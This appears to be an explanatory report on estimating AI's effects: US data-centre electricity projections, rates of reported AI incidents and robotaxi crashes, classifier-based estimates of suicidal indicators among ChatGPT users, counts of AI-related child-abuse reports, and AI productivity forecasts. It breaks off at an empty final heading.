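A PUE of 1 would mean that all of a data centre's electricity went to its computing equipment. Smith and colleagues estimate an average of 1.136 in 2030 for sites that serve AI equipment, which raises the example server's total to about 18,500 kilowatt-hours. Their estimated average for all US data centres falls from 1.55 in 2018 to 1.45 in 2024 and 1.36 in 2030, as more servers move into efficient, liquid-cooled buildings. At 1.36, the same server's total would be 22,200 kilowatt-hours.

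The published results suggest that the effective multiplier for AI servers is closer to the second value. One scenario cuts shipments of AI chips by 15%, which should reduce AI servers' electricity use of 357 terawatt-hours by at most 54. The national total falls by 71, even though the electricity used by conventional servers, storage and networking stays the same. That implies a multiplier of at least 1.3. Many AI servers in the model may be in less efficient buildings, or the team may have applied a broader average. If every AI server had a PUE of 1.136, the projection for 2030 would be about 60 to 70 terawatt-hours lower.

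### Results for the United States

Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centres used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. Their projections for 2030 follow, where ASICs are chips designed for one type of work, such as Google's TPUs.

| Scenario | What changes | Terawatt-hours in 2030 | Difference from reference case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference case | – | 649 | – |
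| Consolidated deployment | 15% fewer AI chips | 578 | −10.8% |
| High ASIC | 15% more ASICs | 664 | +2.4% |
| Low accelerator lifetime | AI servers last 4 years instead of 5 | 590 | −9.1% |
| High inference energy | Idle power and inference utilisation both 30% instead of 20% | 782 | +20.6% |
| Compounded, low | Every varied input at its lowest value | 521 | −19.6% |
| Compounded, high | Every varied input at its highest value | 843 | +29.9% |

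In the reference case, data centres add 457 terawatt-hours between 2024 and 2030, a third of the expected growth in US electricity use. This share depends on a forecast of total US electricity use by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees the grid's reliability. Smith and colleagues divide data centres' use in every scenario by the same forecast, about 5,500 terawatt-hours. But if data centres used 843 terawatt-hours and other customers' use didn't change, the national total would be higher, and data centres' share would be 14.8% instead of the published 15.3%.

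### Why the widest range has no probability

Smith and colleagues call the range from 521 to 843 terawatt-hours a stress test. They consider it unlikely that all the inputs would reach their extremes together, and they don't say how likely the true value is to fall inside the range. To calculate that, they would need a probability distribution for each input and the correlations between inputs. Nobody has estimated, for example, the probability that idle AI servers draw 30% of their rated power.

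If the changes were independent and equally extreme, combining them as logarithms would give a range of roughly 560 to 790 terawatt-hours, about 30% narrower than the published one. But some of the inputs are probably related. If manufacturers ship fewer chips than expected, operators will probably run each one harder to meet the same demand, so the two effects would partly cancel. The highest total requires both more chips and heavier use of each, which would take a much larger increase in demand.

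The range could also be too narrow, because it leaves out several uncertainties. The lab varied PUE and operating power in its 2024 report but keeps both fixed in the update, because it considers its measurements and simulations of them reliable. Every scenario also starts from IDC's shipment forecasts, although buyers place orders only six months to two years ahead. The totals of 521 and 843 are therefore not outer limits, and at least one well-known projection is below 521.

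### The weakest inputs

The result depends heavily on how busy inference servers are. Smith and colleagues assume that training's share of AI servers' power falls from about 35% in 2024 to 20% in 2030, which leaves 80% for inference.

The 2024 report put the utilisation of inference servers at 40%. Industry experts later told the team that it was probably much lower, because operators need enough servers for the busiest hours and many are lightly used the rest of the time. The team switched to the estimates it already used for conventional servers in companies' own data centres, which rise from 10% in 2014 to 20% in 2030. For the example server, using 20% instead of 40% lowers average power by 26%.

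Several experts supported the change, but none had data to confirm it, and they may be repeating the same rule of thumb. The original 40% had little or no measured data behind it either. One reason to expect higher utilisation is that a company short of chips can fill quiet hours with training or other work that isn't urgent.

The ambiguity of "utilisation" also makes some of the evidence hard to interpret. As evidence that AI chips can last longer than five years, Smith and colleagues cite a news report in which Google claims "100% utilization" for eight-year-old TPUs. Google may have meant that all the chips were in use, not that they were all computing at full speed.

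Experts disagreed about how much power servers draw when idle. Measurements from Brookhaven National Laboratory support the reference value of 20% of rated power, and a hardware architect at a large chip manufacturer confirmed it. Other experts suggested that the share could reach 50% in commercial AI data centres, where operators can change the factory settings to keep servers in a more active state. This makes the servers respond faster but uses more electricity. Both estimates could be right if the 20% figure applies to servers with factory settings and the higher figure to servers in commercial use.

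For the example server, the two inputs have these effects:

| Idle power (share of rated) | Utilisation | Average power (kilowatts) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 1.86 | – |
| 20% | 30% | 2.19 | +18% |
| 30% | 20% | 2.34 | +26% |
| 30% | 30% | 2.61 | +40% |
| 50% | 20% | 3.30 | +77% |

The fourth row matches the high inference energy scenario, which adds 133 terawatt-hours to the national total. Smith and colleagues chose 30% for idle power to match conventional servers, so it is neither a measurement of AI servers nor the highest value experts proposed. If idle power were 50% at all inference servers, scaling up from the example would give a national total of roughly 900 terawatt-hours in 2030, which is above the highest total in the stress test.

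Metering a sample of commercial inference servers would show their average power directly. An analyst could then multiply that average by the number of servers without knowing the idle fraction or the utilisation. The sample would have to cover several operators, since their settings and customers' habits differ.

### Why projections disagree

The lab's two reports use the same method, so the differences between them come from the inputs. In 2024, the lab projected that data centres would use 6.7% to 12.0% of US electricity in 2028, without giving a central estimate. The new reference case is 464 terawatt-hours for that year, in the middle of the old range. This only weakly confirms the earlier projection, because large changes to the inputs partly cancelled out. Fewer GPU shipments and less busy inference servers reduced the estimate, while adding ASICs and more powerful chips raised it.

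Estimates for past years can also change when their inputs are revised. The 192 terawatt-hours for 2024 is at the low end of the lab's previous estimate, mainly because IDC reduced its count of GPUs shipped in 2023 and 2024 and the team revised its assumptions about inference.

The gap between Berkeley Lab's projection and the International Energy Agency's is larger. In early 2025, the agency projected that US data centres would use about 430 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, compared with the lab's 649. Smith and colleagues describe the two methods as broadly consistent and point to different assumptions about future shipments of servers and AI chips. The agency also published its projection before the shipment data the lab used were available.

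Newer data probably don't explain the whole gap, because the IEA's global projection changed little between 2025 and 2026. In April 2026 the agency estimated that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 and projected that they would use 950 in 2030. Kitson (2026) reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* that the agency projected about 1,000 for 2030 in its November outlook.

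These global totals are hard to reconcile with Berkeley Lab's projection for the United States. The lab's growth rate implies about 234 terawatt-hours for US data centres in 2025, which leaves about 250 for the rest of the world. The lab projects 649 for the United States in 2030, which leaves 300 to 350 of the agency's totals for other countries. Electricity use outside the United States would grow by only 20–40% in five years while US use nearly tripled, and the US share would rise from 48% to at least 65%. Either the lab's US projection is too high, the agency's global projection is too low, or data centres are about to become far more concentrated in the United States.

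Part of the disagreement could come from how the two organisations treat shortages. IEA finds that shortages of grid connections, memory chips and other equipment have made faster near-term growth less likely. The lab's scenarios don't include any major change in the availability of grid power. IDC's forecasts already reflect limited chip supply, but a company can receive a server before it has the electricity to run it. Better shipment data wouldn't remove this difference in method.

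Another possible cause is missing data on where chips are installed. IDC gives only a global figure for ASICs, and Smith and colleagues assign all of them to the United States, although Google also rents out TPUs in countries such as the Netherlands and Taiwan. The effect is probably modest. Adding 15% more ASICs raises the 2030 total by 15 terawatt-hours, so all the ASICs account for about 100 terawatt-hours. If a third of them were abroad, the US total would be about 33 terawatt-hours lower, which is only 15% of the gap with the agency's figure.

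The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the power industry, gives a wider range. Its February 2026 scenarios, as reported by Smith and colleagues, run from roughly 390 to 800 terawatt-hours for the United States in 2030. That range includes both the agency's 430 and the lab's 649, so it doesn't help planners choose between them. The agency's figure is also well below 521, the bottom of the lab's stress test, so a planner who treated the stress test as the full range of expert opinion would miss the agency's estimate.

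### From connection requests to electricity

A national model doesn't show a utility which substation will need more capacity. Utilities therefore often start from the applications that data-centre developers make for grid connections. The calculation is:

annual electricity = requested capacity × share built × average use of the connection × 8,760 hours

The total capacity requested from utilities usually overstates demand. A developer who wants to build one data centre may apply to three utilities and choose whichever can connect it first, so the total counts the same data centre three times. Other applicants own land but have no tenant, and apply because a site with a grid connection is worth more. As long as applying is cheap and waiting times are long, both kinds of applicant have good reason to join the queue early.

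Suppose the utilities in a region have received requests for 20 gigawatts of connection capacity. Removing duplicates leaves 12 gigawatts, and developers build half of that. If the finished sites use 50% of their capacity on average, they draw 3 gigawatts, or 26 terawatt-hours a year. An analyst who multiplied the 20 gigawatts by 8,760 hours would get 175 terawatt-hours, nearly seven times as much.

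Even the sites that developers build may draw less power than requested, especially at first. The IEA notes that data centres fill up with servers gradually and often start with a larger connection than they need. Their actual peak demand is therefore uncertain.

Evidence on how many projects get built is limited. The agency used satellite images to track US data-centre projects that plan to generate their own electricity from natural gas, and found that about one-fifth had started clearing land or building. This isn't a completion rate, because some of the other projects may be waiting for permits or turbines, and some that have started may never finish. Projects with their own power stations may also differ from those waiting for a grid connection.

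Total electricity use depends heavily on how much of the planned capacity gets built. According to 东方财富网's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial site, the International Energy Agency's November outlook counts fewer than 100 large AI projects that would together need 50 gigawatts, about the peak demand of the United Kingdom. Running continuously at that level, they would use 438 terawatt-hours a year, almost as much as all the world's data centres used in 2025. If developers built only a fifth of that capacity, it would use 88 terawatt-hours. In the same outlook, the agency warns that in some of the main growth markets, planned data centres would need more power than the market's current peak demand if developers built them all.

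Grid-connection requests can also miss some demand, because a data centre that generates all its own power may never submit one. Adding up the capacity of on-site generators would overstate demand, because the IEA estimates that a reliable gas-powered site needs 30–70% more generating capacity than its demand. For example, a 100-megawatt data centre could have generators rated at 130 to 170 megawatts.

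Analysts can check the total against the expected supply of servers. In Berkeley Lab's reference case, data centres need about 104 gigawatts of new grid connections between 2024 and 2030, assuming they use half of their connected capacity on average. If US developers requested 300 gigawatts for the same period, most of those sites would have no servers to install unless shipments far exceeded IDC's forecast. A utility can't use this check to predict which of its own applicants will build. It needs evidence about each project, such as a signed contract, a large deposit or an order for equipment. It can then give projects with stronger evidence more weight in its forecast.

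## Estimating how often AI incidents happen

To work out how often AI causes harm, an analyst needs a rate:

incident rate = number of incidents ÷ exposure

Exposure is the amount of activity in which an incident could have happened, such as miles driven or conversations held. Most published figures on AI incidents have no exposure attached. They count the incidents that somebody noticed and wrote down:

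recorded incidents = exposure × true rate × share of incidents recorded

A count of reported AI incidents can double because people use AI twice as much, because each use is twice as likely to cause an incident, or because journalists report twice as large a share of incidents. The count also depends on whether the definition of an incident includes near misses, copyright violations or deliberate deepfakes.

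### Two databases built from news

The AI Incident Database, which Booth (2026) describes in TIME as a crowd-sourced repository of media reports, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. These figures come from Stanford University's AI Index, as reported by the security blog RockCyber. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a second tracker that finds incidents automatically. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the tracker relies on a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Another OECD page gives 150,000 news sources and over a million stories a day, so the size of the search is unclear.

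The trackers also define incidents differently. Our World in Data (2026) says the AI Incident Database includes cases where AI "caused or nearly caused harm". OECD's definition, quoted by beSpacific, requires that AI directly or indirectly led to harm, and its monitor tracks hazards separately. OECD's list of harms includes breaches of intellectual property law, so a copyright violation and a fatal crash can each count as one incident.

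Recorded incidents rose 55%, from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, but this doesn't show that AI became 55% more dangerous. If people used AI twice as much in 2025 as in 2024, recorded incidents per use fell by 22%. The 2025 count also isn't final. TechRound reports 346 incidents for that year from the same database, and Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the database keeps updating past years.

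Short-term trends in the AI Incident Database depend partly on when its editors add older incidents. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports that the database added 108 incident numbers from November 2025 to January 2026 and 148 from May to July. The numbering implies 109 for the three months in between. The latest figure is more than a third higher, but Atherton explains that some of the new entries came from working through older reporting, including a concentrated set of reports from Kosovo and a number of autonomous-vehicle incidents. The database has a page that shows the gap between each incident and its first published report, which can help an analyst judge how incomplete the most recent months are.

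The kinds of incident have also changed. MIT finds that systems for generating video, voice or images now account for around half of reported incidents, after a dramatic increase since 2022. The count includes visible misuse more reliably than quiet errors. Reporters can easily find and illustrate a deepfake of a politician, but a flawed automated loan decision may never reach the news, because the applicant may not know that software made it.

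Adding the two trackers' counts together would count many events twice, because both draw on the news. The counts are also hard to compare. A search for incidents involving workers found 600 in OECD's monitor and 57 in the AI Incident Database, a difference that reflects how the trackers collect and label events. OECD's *Event Registry data* describes a detection method that the monitor used only until November 2024, so a change in the monitor's counts around that date could come from the new method. The trackers are useful for finding examples and new types of harm, but neither can supply the numerator of a rate unless someone estimates what share of incidents it captures.

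### What mandatory reports will add

Two state laws will produce incident counts that don't depend on press coverage. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours. Regulators will learn of some events that companies would otherwise keep private, and they will know which companies had a duty to report.

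The laws cover only a small part of AI harm. California's definition concerns severe events, such as losing control of a model and causing death or injury as a result. Most deepfakes, scams and wrongful decisions fall outside it. The laws also don't require developers to report the number of conversations or agent tasks, so the reports alone won't give a rate. Developers can't report incidents they haven't noticed. Adding the two states' totals would also count any incident reported to both states twice.

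A new reporting duty can also make incidents appear to surge in its first years. In 2024, a law required platforms to report child sex trafficking to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the US tipline for online child sexual exploitation. Platforms filed 8,480 such reports in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). NCMEC attributes the twelvefold rise to the law and considers the new figure a more realistic picture of an existing problem. An increase in AI incident reports in 2027 would need to be read the same way until reports had been collected under unchanged rules for several years.

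### Robotaxi crashes per mile

Incident rates are much more reliable for driverless cars, because every mile is logged and human drivers provide a comparison. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The table compares their crashes per million miles with those of human drivers in the same areas.

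| Outcome of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Matching the two columns took several adjustments, starting with the unit. US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. Waymo counts its own vehicles that were in crashes, so the vehicle rate is the right kind of benchmark. Using the crash rate would make any robotaxi fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

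Exposure also needs adjusting, because a mile in San Francisco is riskier than a mile in Phoenix. The human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo weights the benchmark by where its cars drive, down to areas within each city, and leaves out freeways. It can't adjust for the time of day, because the public mileage data are yearly averages.

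Then there are the crashes that people never report. Waymo has to report even minor contacts, while the US road-safety regulator estimates that police never hear of 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers. Correcting for this means dividing the police-reported rate by 0.68:

2.56 reported ÷ 0.68 ≈ 3.77 injury crashes per million miles

Without the correction, Waymo's advantage would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo acknowledges that the 32% is a national figure that may not fit its cities, and that it has no simple way to calculate a confidence interval for it. The finding that Waymo has an advantage doesn't depend on the correction, because Waymo made no such correction to the airbag benchmark and its advantage there is also 82%.

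Outside researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) checked the comparison by reading the descriptions of crashes that robotaxi companies had filed with the regulator and judging which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). Only 22% of 736 crashes met that standard (IIHS, 2026, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*). Dividing all the filed reports by mileage and comparing the result with police data would therefore overstate the robotaxis' crash rate several times over.

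Waymo's driverless cars had 64 qualifying crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the human rate as 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Given the chance variation in a count of 64, the true reduction could be from about 60% to 76%. By city, Waymo's crash rate ranged from 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. For injury crashes, IIHS found a reduction of 81%, very close to Waymo's own 82%. The agreement supports Waymo's classification of crashes but can't confirm the mileage, which IIHS also took from Waymo.

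No one can do the same for Waymo's competitors, because they don't disclose their mileage, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026). IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, but without mileage these counts don't show which company's cars were safer. Teoh and colleagues consider their method unsustainable, because someone has to read every description and the number of crashes keeps growing with the fleets.

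### Objections to the Waymo comparison

Some critics accept the arithmetic but want a different benchmark. Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* argues that cities should compare robotaxis with professional drivers, who are safer than the average motorist. This is reasonable, since robotaxis would at first mostly replace taxis and ride-hail cars. Waymo responds that nobody publishes crash and mileage data for professional drivers across a wide range of outcomes.

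An earlier version of the Open Plans report, written with a research programme at Hunter College, made that comparison and put Waymo's rate of crashes with serious injury or death at 1.5 times that of New York's for-hire cars. The researchers have since retracted the safety analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data and definitions, according to an editor's note in *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026). Even with perfect data, the ratio would have meant little because it rested on three Waymo crashes and 16 for-hire ones. With so few events, the 95% interval for a ratio of 1.5 runs from about 0.4 to 5.

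In one of the three, a Tesla driver going 98 miles an hour hit a line of cars at a red light and killed someone, and one of the cars he struck bumped an empty Waymo. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) cites this crash as a reason to distrust the finding. The crash belongs in the count because the human benchmarks also include vehicles whose drivers did nothing wrong, but this one event made up a third of Waymo's total.

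Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor of engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, said in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that Waymo would need to drive a billion miles before anyone knew how its fatality rate compares with that of human drivers, and that most of its data come from places with relatively good driving conditions. Waymo agrees that it has too few miles to judge deaths separately, and that its benchmarks include no appreciable snow. The 82% reduction in injury crashes therefore applies to the streets and weather where Waymo has driven, and is weaker evidence of how it would perform in Boston in January.

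### When no incidents have happened

Waymo's table of results by city shows serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta as 100% below the human benchmark, because there were none. A count of zero doesn't mean that the risk is zero. If each of *n* independent trials has a probability *p* of an incident, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the record:

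*p* ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It works for miles as well as for trials:

| City | Miles (millions) | Upper 95% bound, serious crashes per million miles | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The Los Angeles data are strong evidence that Waymo's serious crash rate is well below that of human drivers, but the Austin data are barely enough to show a difference. In Atlanta, we would expect human drivers to have about two serious crashes over the distance Waymo drove, with about a 15% chance of having none. The "100%" reduction there is therefore compatible with a Waymo rate above the human average.

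The same rule shows why deaths take so long to assess. The New Republic gives 36,640 US traffic deaths for last year, or one per 87 million miles over roughly 3.2 trillion miles driven. A company would have to drive about 260 million miles without a death to show it was no worse than average. *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, an older post by Koopman from when Waymo provided 50,000 paid rides a week, estimated that this would take perhaps 20 years. Waymo has now driven slightly more than 260 million miles, but the San Francisco crash involved a death. With one event, the upper bound is 4.7 ÷ *n* instead of 3 ÷ *n*, so the distance required rises to over 400 million miles.

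### Signs of suicidal planning among ChatGPT users

Software often does the counting when an event is hidden in billions of conversations. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated that 0.15% of the users active in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users at the time, so journalists multiplied:

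800 million × 0.15% = 1.2 million people a week

Dataconomy (2025) wrote that "precisely 0.15 percent" of users have such conversations. OpenAI had called the figure an initial analysis that might change materially.

The difficulty is that a classifier makes mistakes, and for rare events the mistakes can outnumber the real cases. Its sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of everyone else that it correctly leaves alone. The share of users it flags includes both correct and false flags:

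flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

OpenAI hasn't published either accuracy figure, so the values here are assumptions. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%:

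(0.0015 + 0.999 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.0005 ÷ 0.899 ≈ 0.056%

That is about 445,000 people instead of 1.2 million. The classifier would have found 400,000 of them and wrongly flagged another 800,000 users, so two out of three flags would be false even though it classified 99.9% of the unaffected users correctly. The table keeps sensitivity at 90% and varies the specificity.

| Assumed specificity | Corrected share | People per week |
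|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.167% | 1.33 million |
| 99.99% | 0.156% | 1.24 million |
| 99.95% | 0.111% | 890,000 |
| 99.9% | 0.056% | 445,000 |
| 99.85% | 0% | 0 |
| 99.8% | below zero | impossible |

If specificity were 99.8%, false flags alone would come to 0.2% of users, more than the 0.15% observed. An analyst who knows only that specificity is near 99.8% or 99.9% therefore can't rule out a true share of zero from the classifier's output. Some of so many people will certainly be in crisis, but the output adds little information about how many.

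The estimate could also be too low. If the classifier had no false positives but missed half of the real cases, the true number would be 2.4 million. OpenAI acknowledged in an earlier post about blocking harmful content that its classifier sometimes underestimates severity, though this may not be the system behind the 0.15%.

OpenAI disclosed only qualitative information. In a footnote, it says that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases, and that even a highly accurate test for a disease affecting one person in 10,000 may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI doesn't say whether the 0.15% is the raw share of flagged users or a corrected figure. If the figure is already corrected, applying Rogan–Gladen would wrongly correct it a second time. OpenAI could settle most of this by publishing the results of a human review of a few thousand flagged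 and unflagged conversations, although the unflagged sample would have to be very large to find the rare missed cases.

Even if the 0.15% figure were exactly right, it would measure how many users show distress in a given week, not the rate of harm caused by AI, because many of them would have been distressed without ChatGPT. Multiplying it by 52 would overstate the yearly figure, because some of the same people will appear in many weeks. Adding it to OpenAI's figures for possible psychosis or mania (0.07%) and for emotional reliance on ChatGPT (0.15%) would double-count users who are in more than one group.

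### Failure rates from adversarial tests

OpenAI's post also reports that its new model behaved as intended 91% of the time in a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were highly likely to produce bad responses, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. Multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.2 million people to get 108,000 failures a week would therefore be a mistake.

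As with short and long chatbot queries, the valid calculation estimates failures separately for each type of conversation and adds them up. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of 1.2 million conversations are as hard as the test and fail 9% of the time, while the rest fail 0.1% of the time. That makes 2,160 failures among the hard conversations and 1,176 among the others, about 3,300 in all. Applying the 9% rate to every conversation gives a total about 32 times as high. Adversarial tests are still useful for finding weaknesses and comparing models, but the share of real conversations that resemble the test has to come from another source.

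Relative improvements don't carry over reliably from difficult conversations to real traffic either. On difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, the share of bad responses fell from 73% to 8%, an 89% reduction, but OpenAI estimates a 65% reduction in real traffic. Since it doesn't give the starting rate there, outsiders can't calculate how many bad responses remain.

The rule of three also applies only to the kind of conversations sampled. If a model made no errors in 1,000 conversations drawn at random from real use, its failure rate in real use would probably be below 0.3%. If the conversations came from a test designer, that bound would apply only to conversations like the designer's.

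### AI-related reports of child abuse material

A total can be badly misleading when nobody checks its parts, as the count of reports to NCMEC shows. According to NCMEC, companies reported 4,700 cases linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Read as a trend, this is a 22-fold rise from 2024 to 2025.

Amazon's AI division submitted 1.1 million of the 2025 reports. It had scanned its model training data and reported files that matched a database of known abuse images. None of its reports concerned AI-generated material, according to a January 2026 Bloomberg investigation cited in Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. Amazon said it had set the matching threshold so broadly that a high percentage of the matches were false. In an interview quoted in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), NCMEC's tipline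 director called the company "an outlier" and said its reports contained almost no information about where the files came from.

The reports were easy to misread because the reporting form has one checkbox labelled "Generative AI", which companies tick for new AI-generated images, for old images in training data and for text requests that a model refused. In July 2025 The New York Times presented the 485,000 reports from the first half of the year as a flood of AI-generated images. At least 78% of those reports, the 380,000 from Amazon, involved no such images. Pfefferkorn found the same mistake in a press release for a Senate bill six months later.

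The size of the problem in 2025 depends on which reports one counts:

| What the figure includes | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Any link to generative AI | 1.5 million |
| The same, without Amazon's AI division | 400,000 |
| Users possessing, making or trying to make AI abuse material, including by altering existing files | 182,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated material | 7,000 |

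NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives the figure of 182,000. About 145,000 of these involve users who altered existing abuse files with AI tools. Another 133,000 reports lacked the information NCMEC needed to tell how AI was involved, so the figures in the last two rows could be too low.

The trend is still unclear with Amazon's reports removed. A later version of NCMEC's page gives "more than 400,000" for 2025 without Amazon but keeps 67,000 for 2024, which implies sixfold growth. Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports in 2024. If the 67,000 includes all of them, the other companies' reports rose from about 36,000 to more than 400,000, or about elevenfold. Part of that rise may come from more companies scanning for such material or ticking the box.

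Pfefferkorn concluded in January that there were very few reports of AI-generated abuse material and that there had never been a massive increase. The breakdown NCMEC published in March supports her conclusion for newly generated images but not for AI misuse as a whole, since 182,000 reports is a substantial number. The next change in the total may be just as hard to interpret. NCMEC reports that Amazon's submissions improved significantly in early 2026, so the total could fall sharply without any change in how often people use AI to abuse children.

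## Estimating economic impact

Because nobody can observe the economy as it would have been without AI, economists estimate AI's contribution from smaller effects that they can observe, such as how much faster people finish particular tasks with AI. They report the result as a change in one of two measures. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital, and labour productivity is output per hour worked. When TFP rises, firms usually invest in more equipment, which raises output per hour further, so the standard conversion is:

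labour productivity gain = TFP gain ÷ labour's share of income

With a labour share of 0.64, a 1 percentage point gain in TFP becomes a gain of about 1.6 points in labour productivity. Comparing one economist's TFP figure with another's labour productivity figure will exaggerate or hide a disagreement by that factor.

### Hulten's theorem and Acemoglu's calculation

Hulten's theorem links cost savings on single tasks to productivity across the whole economy. If a task accounts for 5% of GDP and becomes 10% cheaper, total factor productivity (TFP) rises by about 5% × 10%, or 0.5%, because the economy can produce the same goods with 0.5% fewer resources. People will shift towards whatever has become cheaper, but in an efficient market this adds little while the savings are small, since the last dollar spent on each activity was already about equally useful. The theorem holds for small changes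 in competitive markets.

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used the theorem to estimate the effect of AI in the United States over ten years:

TFP gain = share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI × share of those tasks worth automating × labour cost saved per task × labour's share of cost

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, set out where his inputs came from:

1. Eloundou and colleagues estimated that tasks making up 19.9% of GDP are exposed, meaning that language models could significantly reduce the time they take.
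2. Svanberg and colleagues found that US firms would save money by automating 23% of the tasks that computer vision could do. That leaves 4.6% of GDP.
3. Noy and Zhang measured a gain of 40% on professional writing tasks, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured 14% in customer service. The average is 27%.
4. Labour makes up 57% of costs, after adjusting for which industries are exposed.

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.0070

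The gain is 0.7% over the whole decade, or about 0.07% a year, so reading it as an annual figure makes the estimate ten times too large. In Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen stressed that the figure is not annual, because 0.7 points every year would have seemed plausible to him.

Acemoglu's headline figure was 0.71% in April 2024 and 0.66% by August, when he explained the calculation in Fortune (2024). The share of tasks was still 4.6%, so the saving on each task must have fallen, from 15.4% of total cost to about 14.3%. If the labour saving stayed at 27%, labour's share of cost fell from 0.57 to about 0.53. The article describes the resulting 14% as the average productivity gain from AI tools. The figure from customer service is also 14%, apparently by coincidence, so the two are easy to confuse.

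### The same equation with other published values

Aghion and Bunel kept Acemoglu's equation and labour share but looked for other published values of the first three inputs. They found 18.5% to 68% for exposure, 23% to 80% for the share worth automating, and 27% to 40% for the labour saving. Using all the low values in the equation gives TFP growth of 0.07 percentage points a year, and using all the high values gives 1.24.

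Their central figure is 0.68 points, almost ten times Acemoglu's. The gap is the product of three higher inputs: exposure of 60% instead of 19.9% (a factor of 3.0), a share worth automating of 50% instead of 23% (a factor of 2.2), and a labour saving of 40% instead of 27% (a factor of 1.5).

The increase in the second input is the best justified. Acemoglu's 23% reflects firms' costs at the time of the study, and Aghion and Bunel point out that using it for a ten-year forecast assumes AI never gets cheaper. In Svanberg and colleagues' projections, that share reaches about 50% in ten years if costs fall by 22% a year, and about 80% if they halve every year. Computer vision is also a doubtful proxy for chatbots, since a firm can start using a chatbot without building its own system.

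The 60% exposure figure is weaker. It comes from a study by Pizzinelli and colleagues that compared AI with the abilities occupations require, and it is in effect a share of workers in exposed occupations rather than a share of tasks. If those workers spend half their time on exposed tasks, the share of tasks is 30% and the estimate falls to 0.34 points.

The 0.68 points that Aghion and Bunel call a median comes from a single scenario, with exposure near the top of its range and the labour saving at the very top. If each input were equally likely to lie anywhere in its range, independently of the others, the mean would be 0.43 points and only about 13% of outcomes would exceed 0.68. Aghion, Bunel and Jaravel, in *Ignore the doomsayers*, later described 0.68 as a lower bound because it leaves out AI's effect on research. The high inputs could raise the estimate by more than this omission lowers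 it.

Other methods don't use task data. Aghion and Bunel calculate that labour productivity growth rose by 1.3 points in Europe's electricity boom of the 1920s and by 0.8 points in the American computer boom around 2000. Their estimate of 0.68 points of TFP converts to about 1.1 points of labour productivity, which is within that range. The comparison assumes that AI resembles those two technologies rather than the many that had no visible effect on growth. Jonathan Haskel of Imperial College London starts from investment in software, data and research. His central estimate, in a talk abstract published by MS2Discovery, is up to 1 point of labour productivity a year in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe.

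### Anthropic's estimate and its two reductions

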